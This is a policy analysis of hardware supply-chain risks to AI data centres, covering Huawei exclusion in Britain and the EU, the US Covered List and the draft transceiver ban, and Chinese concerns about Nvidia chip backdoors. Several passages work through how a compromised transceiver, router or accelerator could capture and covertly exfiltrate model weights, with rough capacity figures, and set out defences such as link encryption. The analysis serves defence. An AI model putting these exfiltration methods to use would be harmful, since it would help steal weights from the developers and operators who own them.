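Chinese hackers have also got into telecoms networks without a supplier's help. In August 2025 the United States and allied governments published a joint advisory on a campaign by hackers working for the Chinese state, whose activity overlaps with that of a group the security industry calls Salt Typhoon. The campaign had targeted more than 200 American companies and reached 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025).

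According to CISA (2025), the attackers exploited flaws in the large routers at the core of telecoms networks and at the points where those networks connect to customers. Operators find these routers hard to monitor. Once inside, the attackers often altered the router's firmware and settings to keep their access. Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon cyberattacks updated threat assessment and recommended mitigations* adds that they often got in through publicly known flaws, which owners can usually patch.

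The attackers controlled machines that carry other people's traffic and could choose their targets remotely. A backdoor installed at the factory would have given them little more. Rules about where a router's manufacturer is headquartered do not address unpatched flaws in the router.

An AI developer can protect weights from a compromised router by encrypting them before they reach it, whether the attacker got in through a backdoor or a bug. But a compromised router at the edge of a data centre can also help an attacker who has already copied the weights from a server to get them out, because that router may be the machine that is supposed to enforce the egress limit.

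### The argument for exclusion

In October 2022, the British government gave its reasons for restricting Huawei in the *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*. The reasons concerned what Huawei could do, or what someone could make it do, and did not include the discovery of a backdoor.

The British government assessed that the Chinese state and its associates had attacked Britain through computer networks, would continue to do so, and looked for weaknesses in telecoms equipment in particular. The Salt Typhoon hacking campaign is strong evidence for this.

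The British government argued that Chinese practice and laws such as the National Intelligence Law of 2017 let the state order companies to act against British interests. It argued that the state could even order individual employees to put a hidden function into the equipment without Huawei's knowledge. Huawei has consistently denied spying for the Chinese Communist Party, according to Briefly's *Huawei counts cost of Western bans as UK business withers*. Even an honest denial would not answer the government's argument, because it concerns orders that Huawei might receive in future or never hear about.

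For the same reason, no record of good behaviour could clear a Chinese supplier. Other governments can also compel or infiltrate companies, as American and West German intelligence did by secretly owning Crypto AG. The argument therefore depends on which governments a buyer considers hostile. Britain may reasonably fear Chinese pressure on Huawei more than American pressure on Cisco, but a country on worse terms with Washington could conclude the opposite.

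A supplier that maintains its equipment can change it after an inspection, so a clean inspection soon goes out of date. The government therefore barred operators from installing Huawei's updates until someone had evaluated them, except for urgent fixes. It also required operators to watch any remote access by Huawei staff in real time. Operators can manage the risk from updates to some extent this way, though this takes extra work. But the government thought it too dangerous to let Huawei run any part of a network on an operator's behalf, because that role gives access to so much sensitive data.

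Inspection cannot keep pace with product updates. If a product is updated every three months and inspectors see it every two years, they miss seven updates out of eight. American sanctions made the problem much worse. In January 2020 Britain was still prepared to keep Huawei in its networks within limits. In May the United States cut the company off from chips made with American technology, and in July Britain decided to remove it from 5G altogether. The government feared that Huawei would turn to unfamiliar components and design tools that nobody could properly check. This was a real obstacle for the inspectors, although critics can fairly reply that Washington created it.

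China's main objection is to rules based on nationality. Liu (2026), in *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, reported that on 31 July 2026 a spokesperson for China's trade promotion council called on the EU to judge equipment by its performance and to treat all technology alike. The council has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the British findings partly support its position. Anyone can exploit sloppy code, and a quality standard for all suppliers would deal with that better than a ban on one. But a performance test cannot measure whether a government will one day order a supplier to misuse its access.

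Excluding a supplier is also much cheaper for some buyers than for others, because a telecoms operator has to remove working equipment, while an AI developer planning a new data centre can buy from someone else. The case for exclusion is strongest for components that handle readable weights or hold keys, and weaker for a router that carries only encrypted traffic. But traffic patterns can matter even when the traffic is encrypted. The British government banned Huawei from base stations near certain sensitive sites because the number and type of devices connecting to them could itself be revealing.

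### The British removal rules

The government sent its legal directions to 35 telecoms companies, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*. The table gives the main requirements.

| In force from | Restriction on Huawei |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | No new installations in 5G networks, except to maintain existing Huawei equipment |
| After 28 January 2023 | No mobile equipment serving sites important to national security |
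| After 31 July 2023 | At most 35% of each type of 5G base station site, and 35% of 5G traffic |
| After 31 October 2023 | At most 35% of the premises that full-fibre and other gigabit networks reach |
| After 31 December 2023 | No role in core functions, where networks keep their most sensitive data |
| After 31 December 2025 | No high-capacity transmission equipment in core networks |
| After 31 December 2027 | No equipment or services in any part of a 5G network |

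The government originally wanted Huawei out of the core by January 2023. Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear* reports that it allowed almost another year after the operator BT blamed the pandemic for delays and warned that moving too fast could cause outages. Operators have had to pay for the replacements without public money, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Huawei can stay in fixed fibre networks after 2027, within the cap and subject to checks on its equipment and updates.

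At the end of 2026, only the 2027 deadline remains. In April, Narayan told Parliament that the regulator Ofcom was monitoring compliance and that the government was updating its security code for operators (*Telecommunications*, 2026). The public will probably learn less about the remaining equipment. The government has closed the HCSEC oversight board in favour of what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported in August that the government is also breaking up the ministry responsible for the rules.

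### The EU's retreat from naming countries

In 2020 the EU issued its 5G Security Toolbox, a set of recommendations that left each member state to decide what to do about risky suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed going much further in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act (Charalambous and Michael, 2026, *The spotlight on suppliers*). The proposal allowed the EU to designate a whole country as a cybersecurity risk, treat suppliers with ties to it as high-risk, and exclude them from essential infrastructure. It gave mobile operators 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment.

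The operators objected to the cost. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of their trade association, estimated that removal would cost up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure (Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that the heads of 17 European operators warned in October that forced removal could use up the money they needed to build 5G and 6G networks (*Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*, 2026). Both claims come from the industry that would have to pay, though the British experience suggests that its worries about speed are genuine. EU governments have proposed more flexible deadlines that take account of the risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*).

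By the end of November 2026 the member states had reportedly dropped the power to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Politico report that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove their equipment, including Huawei's. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. Regulators would also have more work, because they would have to make the argument from legal compulsion separately for each company, even though it applies to every company a state controls.

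The British directions cover only public telecoms networks, so they do not stop an AI developer from installing Huawei switches in its own data centre. American rules restrict private purchases more, because equipment on the US Covered List cannot get the authorisation that most electronics need for import and sale.

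## Chinese optical modules in AI data centres and the US import restrictions

In August 2026 Reuters reported that American officials were drafting an import ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, small modules that connect machines to fibre-optic cables. The officials hope that acting early will spare AI data centres a clean-up like the one in Britain, where operators are still removing Huawei equipment more than six years after the government decided against it. Whether a ban would protect model weights depends on what a transceiver can do with the data that passes through it.

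### Inside a transceiver

Copper wires lose a fast electrical signal within a few metres, so designers often use copper inside a rack and fibre between racks. Each end of a fibre needs a transceiver, which converts between electrical signals and light. Most transceivers are metal modules about the size of a finger that slide into a port on a switch or network card. A common type in AI clusters carries 800 gigabits per second, and the next generation carries 1.6 terabits.

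Besides its lasers and light detectors, a fast module contains two chips that matter for security. The signal processor handles all the traffic, cleaning up the electrical signal and preparing it for the laser. The microcontroller runs the module's firmware. It sets the laser's power, monitors the temperature and reports the module's serial number to the switch over a separate connection that carries at most one megabit per second. Operators can usually install new firmware over the same connection.

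The traffic doesn't normally pass through the module's microcontroller, so malicious firmware there couldn't simply read the weights. It could turn off the laser, or send the switch malformed messages to try to exploit a flaw in the switch's software. To read the data, a thief would need an altered signal processor or an extra chip in the path of the traffic. The signal processors in Chinese modules mostly come from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. A Chinese module assembler could still add or swap a chip, but it usually doesn't design the signal processor, which is the chip best placed to read the data.

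### What a malicious module could steal

A link's value to a thief depends on what it connects. A link from a storage server may carry the whole weights file whenever other machines load the model. Links between racks mostly carry intermediate results. Links between sites carry checkpoints, datasets, and the updates that keep a model consistent when several sites train it together.

Suppose a thief has a malicious 800-gigabit module on a storage link. A terabyte of weights passes through it very quickly:

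8 trillion bits / 800 billion bits per second = 10 seconds

The module has no room to store that much data. With a gigabyte of hidden memory, it could hold a hundredth of a second of traffic. It would have to capture a different gigabyte each time the file was loaded, which would take a thousand loads, or the thief would need a thousand modules that each captured a different part. The module would also have to recognise the file, which means reassembling frames from a stream of bits spread over several parallel lanes. Chips can do this, but one would add heat to a module that already draws about 15 watts.

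The stolen data then has to leave the data centre. A module could insert its own frames into gaps in the traffic. At 80 megabits per second, a ten-thousandth of the link's capacity, it could send a terabyte in about 28 hours, and few operators would notice the extra traffic on that link. But a transceiver connects only two machines, so the next switch has to forward the frames. They must also cross the gateway between the cluster and the internet, where an egress limit would stop them like any other large transfer.

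A malicious module on a fibre between sites could send data around the gateway by very slightly varying the brightness of its light, which an accomplice who had tapped the cable could read. But if the traffic is unencrypted, the accomplice can copy it directly without a malicious module.

### What link encryption changes

MACsec, a widely used standard, encrypts Ethernet traffic between neighbouring machines. The sending switch or network card encrypts each frame before it reaches the optical module, so the module receives only encrypted data. MACsec also adds a check value to each frame, and the receiver rejects any frame whose value is wrong. A malicious module can't insert its own frames because it doesn't have the key needed to compute a valid check value.

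MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each frame, or about 2 per cent of a frame carrying 1,500 bytes. Operators need switches and network cards that can encrypt at full speed, and a way to manage keys for many thousands of links. Encryption also adds a slight delay, which matters more in an AI cluster than in an office because thousands of accelerators may be waiting for each other's results.

The encryption must happen outside the module, because a suspect module that encrypts the data itself would have both the readable data and the key. A self-encrypting drive with altered firmware has the same weakness. MACsec decrypts the traffic at every switch, so a compromised switch can still read it. Encrypting from server to server would prevent that, but it is harder to use on links that let one machine write directly into another's memory.

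Encryption can't prevent sabotage, because a malicious module can stop sending light even if it can't read the traffic. A training run could halt if thousands of modules failed on the same day.

### From five companies to whole categories

American law has so far concentrated on who makes the equipment. Its main tool is the Covered List, maintained by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026) traces the list to 2018, when Congress barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. In 2019 the FCC stopped telecoms operators from spending federal subsidies on untrusted suppliers. A law that took effect in March 2020 required the FCC to keep a list, and in March 2021 the first version named the same five companies. Congress also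 provided about $1.9 billion to help smaller operators remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

At first, the list mainly restricted subsidies. It became much more powerful in 2022, when the FCC, on instructions from Congress, stopped authorising new equipment on it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), most devices that can emit radio energy need an authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, including products that have digital circuits but no wireless function.

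The FCC cannot add equipment to the list on its own initiative. Congress, the Commerce Department or another national security body must first determine that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC then updates the list without re-examining that finding.

Until late 2025 the FCC's Covered List named particular companies and their products or services. In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components. It added foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, then foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). A product generally counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65 per cent of the cost. The categories can therefore include American companies' products, as Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced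 Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) points out.

The government has repeatedly had to correct these broad categories. Within weeks of listing drones, the FCC removed some models that the Department of War (the Pentagon) considered safe, and it later removed toy drones. The government also had to narrow its definition of a power inverter a month after listing inverters.

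### The rule on components

On 22 July 2026 the FCC extended the restrictions to parts. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) bars new devices that contain a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a company on the Covered List, if the FCC would refuse the same device from that company. The term covers any part that uses digital techniques and timing pulses at a rate above 9,000 per second. This includes almost every digital chip but excludes screws, cables and simple resistors.

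The FCC argued that a listed company could hide malicious logic in a chip and that the eventual user would be unable to inspect it. Two commenters from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, included optical transceivers among the parts that attackers could exploit. They considered the risks especially acute in data centres, and the FCC agreed.

The FCC's rule applies only to parts from companies that the list names, not to all Chinese transceivers. The FCC considered covering parts from any company under a foreign adversary's control but declined for now, citing a lack of supporting evidence. Innolight and Eoptolink, two of the largest Chinese transceiver makers, are not on the list, according to 华尔街见闻. The rule would therefore stop the FCC from authorising a new switch that contains a Huawei transceiver, but not one that contains an Innolight transceiver.

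The rule covers a chip only if it runs faster than 9,000 pulses per second and comes from a listed company, so it does not cover American signal processors. When the rule took effect on 13 October, 中财网's *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026) reported concern that it might cover the chips inside Chinese modules, since they run far faster than that threshold.

The rule also leaves out software and firmware. This is an important gap for transceivers because a listed company could write malicious firmware for a microcontroller made by someone else. According to Wiley's *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026), the FCC has proposed closing this gap and requiring applicants to list all the hardware and software in their products.

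### The reported ban on transceivers

The Reuters story of 4 August was about a separate measure. Four people familiar with the matter said the FCC was working on a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, according to the summary in China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026). Officials hoped to publish the ban before the end of the year, but they could still change or drop it.

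The absence of transceivers from the FCC's component rule is no evidence that officials have dropped the draft ban. The FCC adopted the rule nearly two weeks before Reuters described the draft, and it could not have added transceivers without a security determination. Some reports treated the rule as a reprieve in September, when it was about to appear in the Federal Register. iNews24's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the final rule left transceivers out and that the industry was relieved.

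*FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, noted in September that the FCC had not announced adding transceivers to its list. Finished modules were still not on the list in mid-October. No addition appears to have become public by early December, and the ban remains a reported draft.

No security determination for transceivers appears to be public, so there is no official text to check for mentions of model weights or training data. The news reports mention stolen data, malware and disruption in general terms. A published determination might be just as vague. The determination for power inverters, which the FCC (2026) quoted when it listed them, refers to a "supply chain vulnerability that could disrupt U.S. economic security". Similar wording could support a ban on transceivers, but outsiders could not tell from it whether the government knew of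 an attack or only feared one.

### Older models and exceptions

The Covered List mainly works by blocking new authorisations. Companies can normally continue to import and sell models that are already authorised, but a new version needs its own authorisation. This protects buyers from a sudden shortage but leaves modules already in data centres in place. A ban on new transceiver models might take effect fairly quickly in practice, because AI companies keep moving to faster modules.

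The FCC has begun to limit this exception for companies on its list. In October 2025 it created a procedure for blocking further imports of equipment it had already authorised. In June 2026 it moved to bar imports of older models from the listed companies, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). It has also proposed an expiry date for authorisations, which currently last indefinitely.

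Keeping old models on sale while restricting changes to them can make them less secure. Under the FCC's 2025 rules, once the government listed routers as a category, even a firmware update could turn an authorised router into prohibited equipment. The FCC waived this rule until 2029 so that owners of foreign-made drones and routers could keep receiving security updates. If it listed transceivers without a similar waiver, operators might be unable to fix known flaws in the ones they already had.

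A manufacturer of a new model in a listed category can apply for conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. Under the guidance for robots and inverters, applicants must describe their ownership, components, supply chain, software, firmware, and current or planned US manufacturing. If either department concludes that the product poses no security risk, the FCC takes it off the list.

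These approvals cover particular models and expire. One FCC notice (2026) listed broadband routers from Calix and Alpha Networks that the Department of War had approved until 22 November 2027. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026) reported that Netgear and Amazon had exemptions until October 2027, and that TP-Link, which separated from its Chinese parent in 2024, had applied for one in April and was still waiting in August.

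The information about components and firmware would help an expert assess a transceiver. A plan to build a factory in the United States is much weaker evidence that the module is safe, and suggests that the process is partly meant to move manufacturing there. The FCC can also grant waivers. According to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*, it gave one to Intel for foreign-made factory robots. Large cloud companies would probably seek waivers too if a transceiver ban threatened to delay their data centres.

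### Procurement law and the Commerce Department

The 2018 ban restricts the government's own purchases of certain equipment from the five named companies, and also its dealings with contractors that use such equipment. An AI developer that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to keep Huawei switches out of its data centres, even though no law stops it from using switches it already owns.

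The 2023 defence act separately restricts government purchases involving chips from certain Chinese manufacturers. Chris McGuire, who commented on the component rule, asked the FCC to add those manufacturers to the Covered List, but the FCC replied that it had no power to do so on its own. In June 2026 the Pentagon added at least one major transceiver maker to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter. The listing affects defence contracts but doesn't ban private buyers from importing a listed company's products.

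Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop standards for how contractors secure the AI systems it buys, covering supply-chain risks, tampering and theft. These standards could require contractors to encrypt their data links regardless of who made the transceivers, which would protect model weights better than banning one country's modules.

Under Executive Order 13873 (2019), the Commerce Department can also block or set conditions on transactions involving communications and computing technology from foreign adversaries. But the administration appears to be using the Covered List instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026). Jeydel, in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, thinks this raises serious questions about the future of the Commerce office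 that handles such cases.

The FCC's Covered List is quicker to use, but the Commerce Department's powers might suit transceivers better, because Commerce could in principle allow a sale on condition that the buyer encrypts the links. The FCC mainly decides whether to authorise a transceiver model, and it does not control how a data centre uses it afterwards.

### How much of the supply is Chinese

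Estimates of China's share of the transceiver market range from just over half to more than 70 per cent, largely because they measure different things. The research firm TrendForce's figure of 56 per cent is based on where the modules are made, according to I-Connect007, although Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026) calls it a market share. Counterpoint, another research firm, counts what Chinese companies ship, including from factories abroad.

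| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 56% | China's share of world optical module output |
| About two thirds | Chinese companies' share of transceivers shipped worldwide in 2025 |
| About 60% | Chinese companies' share of revenue from data-communication transceivers in 2025 |
| Over 70% | Chinese companies' share of shipments of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules |
| 27% | Innolight's share of the world market for data-centre transceivers |

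Innolight and other leading Chinese suppliers have expanded in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024. By 2025, Innolight's factories outside China could meet American demand on their own, according to 华尔街见闻. This helps explain how Chinese companies can have a larger share than China itself. However, the difference between the two figures doesn't measure Chinese companies' production abroad, because foreign companies also make modules in China.

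A US ban on modules made in China would still let Innolight supply the United States from Thailand. A ban on all foreign-made modules, like the restriction on routers, would also affect suppliers in allied countries. A ban on named companies would avoid both problems, but officials would have to keep track of subsidiaries and joint ventures. One Chinese supplier already owns 35 per cent of a joint venture it set up in Singapore.

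Dependence on Chinese companies is greatest for the fastest modules, which matter most for AI clusters. 华尔街见闻 also reports that in April 2026 Google ordered 12 million optical modules of a newer type for its next AI systems, all from Innolight and Eoptolink. American makers such as Lumentum and Coherent have competitive technology but much less capacity.

### Theft, disruption and dependence

Transceivers are a security concern partly because they connect much of the main network, one of the routes that IAPS listed for getting weights out. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that it was best to secure the supply chain from the beginning. China's legal power over its companies, which Britain cited against Huawei, applies to Innolight too.

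The consultancy Gladstone AI warned more broadly, in a 2025 report on American AI data centres covered by TIME, that many critical components come mostly or only from China and that some take years to replace. An attack on the right component could close a data centre for months, and China could prolong the shutdown by delaying spare parts. Gladstone withheld details of the attacks, so outsiders cannot check how practical they are. The warning about spare parts is easier to accept because it depends only on who makes them, not on a hidden chip.

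There is very little public evidence of theft through transceivers. Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban* states that nobody has publicly reported a confirmed case of data access involving a Chinese transceiver supplier. Fusion trades in electronic components, so it has an interest in the market, but the officials behind the draft ban have not publicly cited a case either. As with the Supermicro report, the lack of a public case is strong evidence against a hidden chip in millions of modules, but almost no evidence against a few modules altered for a single buyer.

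The costs are easier to see. *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint, who expected cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to pay more and get less use out of their accelerators. Li (2026) warned in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that a ban could take effect before Western suppliers had enough capacity, delaying clusters and leaving GPUs idle. An accelerator costs far more than the modules that connect it, so even a small shortage of modules could waste a lot of money.

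Project DISCO, the policy blog of a technology trade association, puts the cost of the FCC's existing restrictions on foreign-made products at about $4.4 billion over five years. This is the only broad cost estimate available, and it does not cover transceivers. The association represents companies that would bear some of that cost. It wants more targeted rules, arguing that equipment from a close ally does not pose the same danger as equipment from an adversary.

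China could also retaliate. Its embassy in Washington promised "necessary measures" against any action that caused material harm to its interests. 华尔街见闻 argues that China has leverage through its supply of indium phosphide, a material used in the lasers and light detectors of fast transceivers. Factories outside China need it too, so a ban meant to reduce dependence on China could at first worsen the shortage.

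Modules from a trusted supplier can still be compromised. The NSA altered American routers without their maker's help, and a foreign service could do the same to a shipment from Coherent or Lumentum. The FCC agreed with McGuire that anyone involved in designing or manufacturing a chip can compromise it, whoever assembles the finished device. Changing suppliers would make it harder for the Chinese government to order a company to tamper with its products, but it would not prevent tampering in transit or fix accidental flaws.

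Encrypting data before it reaches the optical module is a better defence against theft than banning Chinese modules, because it works against malicious modules from any country, including those that operators have already installed. A ban makes more sense for modules that do the encrypting themselves, and as protection against sabotage. Even then, phasing in the ban would be safer than imposing it suddenly, since a shortage of modules could idle the data centres that the government wants to protect.

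Nvidia and Broadcom are developing co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. Nvidia says its design is five times as energy-efficient as conventional plug-in modules. TrendForce expects that American restrictions could extend to these products and to complete switches, according to I-Connect007. An operator can swap a plug-in module it distrusts for another maker's, but may have to replace the whole switch if the optics are co-packaged.

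## China's suspicion of Nvidia chips

Chinese officials have the same fear about American chips that American officials have about Chinese optical modules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia had made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The company denied that the chip had a backdoor, and the CAC has not published evidence of one. But the CAC could point to a bill in Congress that would require American companies to make their exported chips traceable.

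An accelerator is also a more serious concern than an optical module because it must hold weights and training data in readable form to compute with them.

### The summons

According to TRT World, the CAC based its concern on American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and on a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia had "mature" technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia could have this technology without including it in the H20, but Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) understood the regulator to mean that the functions were built into the chip.

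Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the notice, in which the CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information and told Nvidia to submit supporting documents. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, supported the summons but still spoke conditionally about what would happen to Nvidia "if" the risks were real, as CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reported.

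Neither side appears to have published what Nvidia submitted. The accusation is less specific than Bloomberg's disputed story about Supermicro, which described a part and how it worked. The NSA's interception of American routers gives China good grounds for general suspicion, although the NSA altered individual shipments rather than the manufacturer's design.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to know where chips are because some are smuggled into China. A company in a third country can buy advanced accelerators legally and then pass them on. In May 2025 a bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act to make such transfers easier to detect. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a press report that the bill left room for further measures, including remote kill switches.

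In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that leaves the method open. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have been illegally diverted. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic on-site audits, which would require nothing new inside the chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that audits at regular intervals would give smugglers time to move whatever they wanted to hide.

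The strictest option would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The usual proposal for doing this relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

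maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × response time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but not closer. The method needs trusted servers in every region where companies sell the chips, and it fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another machine.

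The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Foster has an interest in saying so, but his account is plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

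The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included the bill in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days. Support had grown after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

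The same defence bill would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The newest chips with location checks would therefore go to other countries, whose data centres would have reason to ask Nvidia the same questions the CAC asked.

### Location, shutdown, diagnostics and theft

"Backdoor" has covered four different functions in this dispute. They need different access, and only one of them would let somebody steal a model.

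| Function | What it needs | Public evidence about Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | A secret key in the chip, firmware that signs answers, and a network connection | Nvidia could build it, according to Foster; Fleet Intelligence may reveal the country to the chip's owner |
| Switching the chip off | Firmware that obeys an outside command, or that stops without regular permission | None; Nvidia denies it |
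| Sending diagnostic data | Software that reads temperature, workload and errors, and an outbound connection | Nvidia openly offers it, with the customer's consent |
| Reading weights or training data | Code that copies the accelerator's memory, and a fast way out | None |

A location check doesn't need access to the model, and its messages are tiny. If a dishonest manufacturer hid 100 bytes of stolen weights in every message, leaking a terabyte would take 10 billion messages, or about 19,000 years at one a minute. But an encryption key would fit in a single message, and some kinds of digital signature contain a random-looking number in which a manufacturer could hide it. The check is therefore safest in a chip that never handles the keys that decrypt stored weights.

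A kill switch could shut down a chip when the chip receives a remote command, which an operator can block by disconnecting the chip from outside networks. Or it could shut down the chip unless the chip receives a new signed permission every few weeks, in which case disconnecting it would trigger the shutdown. Neither version needs to read any data, but either could stop thousands of accelerators at once, perhaps during a political crisis.

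A location check would become a kill switch if the chip stopped working whenever it failed to respond. The chip could instead keep running, and the authorities would learn only that it had not responded, which would give them a reason to send an inspector. Because either design is possible, the Commerce Department's rules will matter a great deal if the Chip Security Act passes.

A supplier who receives diagnostic data on the temperature and workload of every chip could estimate how many chips a customer has and when it starts a large training run. No one could rebuild a model from those figures, but the software that collects them often runs with extensive privileges on the server, and a later update could make it collect more. An operator can reduce this risk by testing updates first and controlling what the software sends out, much as Britain required for Huawei's updates.

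A malicious accelerator could read the weights but would need help to get them out, most likely from its driver software on the server. Nvidia writes the driver and also makes network cards. A cluster that uses Nvidia products throughout therefore relies on one company for the chips that read the weights and for much of the equipment that could carry them to the internet gateway.

The CAC cited data security, but the only functions it reportedly named were tracking and remote shutdown. No public evidence shows an Nvidia chip secretly sending out a user's weights or data. This lack of evidence is more informative than it would be for a few intercepted servers, because Chinese companies have bought these chips in large numbers and Chinese security agencies have strong reasons to look for suspicious traffic and publish what they find. A function that regularly leaked data from every H20 would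 probably have been exposed, but a dormant kill switch might not have been, since it would produce no traffic until someone used it.

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded to both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that Nvidia's chips had such functions and argued that they never should, because a permanent control in the hardware is a single point of failure. If an attacker learned how to operate it, every chip would be vulnerable, including those in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, and owners could not remove the control. He rejected the comparison with phone features that let owners find or erase a lost device, because those are optional software that the owner controls.

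Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept copies of the keys so that it could listen with legal authority. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users did not trust it. The example supports Nvidia's argument less well than it appears to. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the strong encryption while preventing the government from recovering their keys, but it didn't let hackers listen in. A location check could fail in the same way if smugglers extracted the key, leaving honest customers no less secure.

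The argument is much stronger against kill switches than against location checks, because somebody with a stolen kill switch key could shut down data centres around the world, rather than just lie about where a chip is. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing both, because either one could make its products harder to sell abroad.

Supporters of built-in checks reply that a narrow function need not be a backdoor. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) notes that advanced AI chips already contain much of what is needed to verify their use, including signature checks on firmware and a private key for attestation. A location check could use the same key to sign a random number, with no command for reading memory or stopping the chip.

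Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that these mechanisms face severe problems if the supplier is untrustworthy, that researchers have repeatedly broken hardware protections, and that nobody can patch a flaw in the circuit after manufacture. The first problem is the one that matters to China. A published design would let the CAC confirm that the intended function is narrow, but the CAC would also want proof that the chip contains nothing else. The British took ten years to get reproducible builds from Huawei, and those covered only the software.

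Nvidia could offer a similar inspection of the H20's firmware. This would help find a kill switch, which would probably need firmware to receive the command or check the permission. But Nvidia would be giving its trade secrets to a government that sponsors its competitors, and the US government would probably object.

Britain argued for excluding Huawei on the grounds that a state could order its companies to add a backdoor. The same argument applies to Nvidia. Nvidia's denial covers its present chips and its own intentions, but not what American law might require later. The Chip Security Act shows that Congress is willing to regulate what exported chips do, though it would not order Nvidia to spy on anyone.

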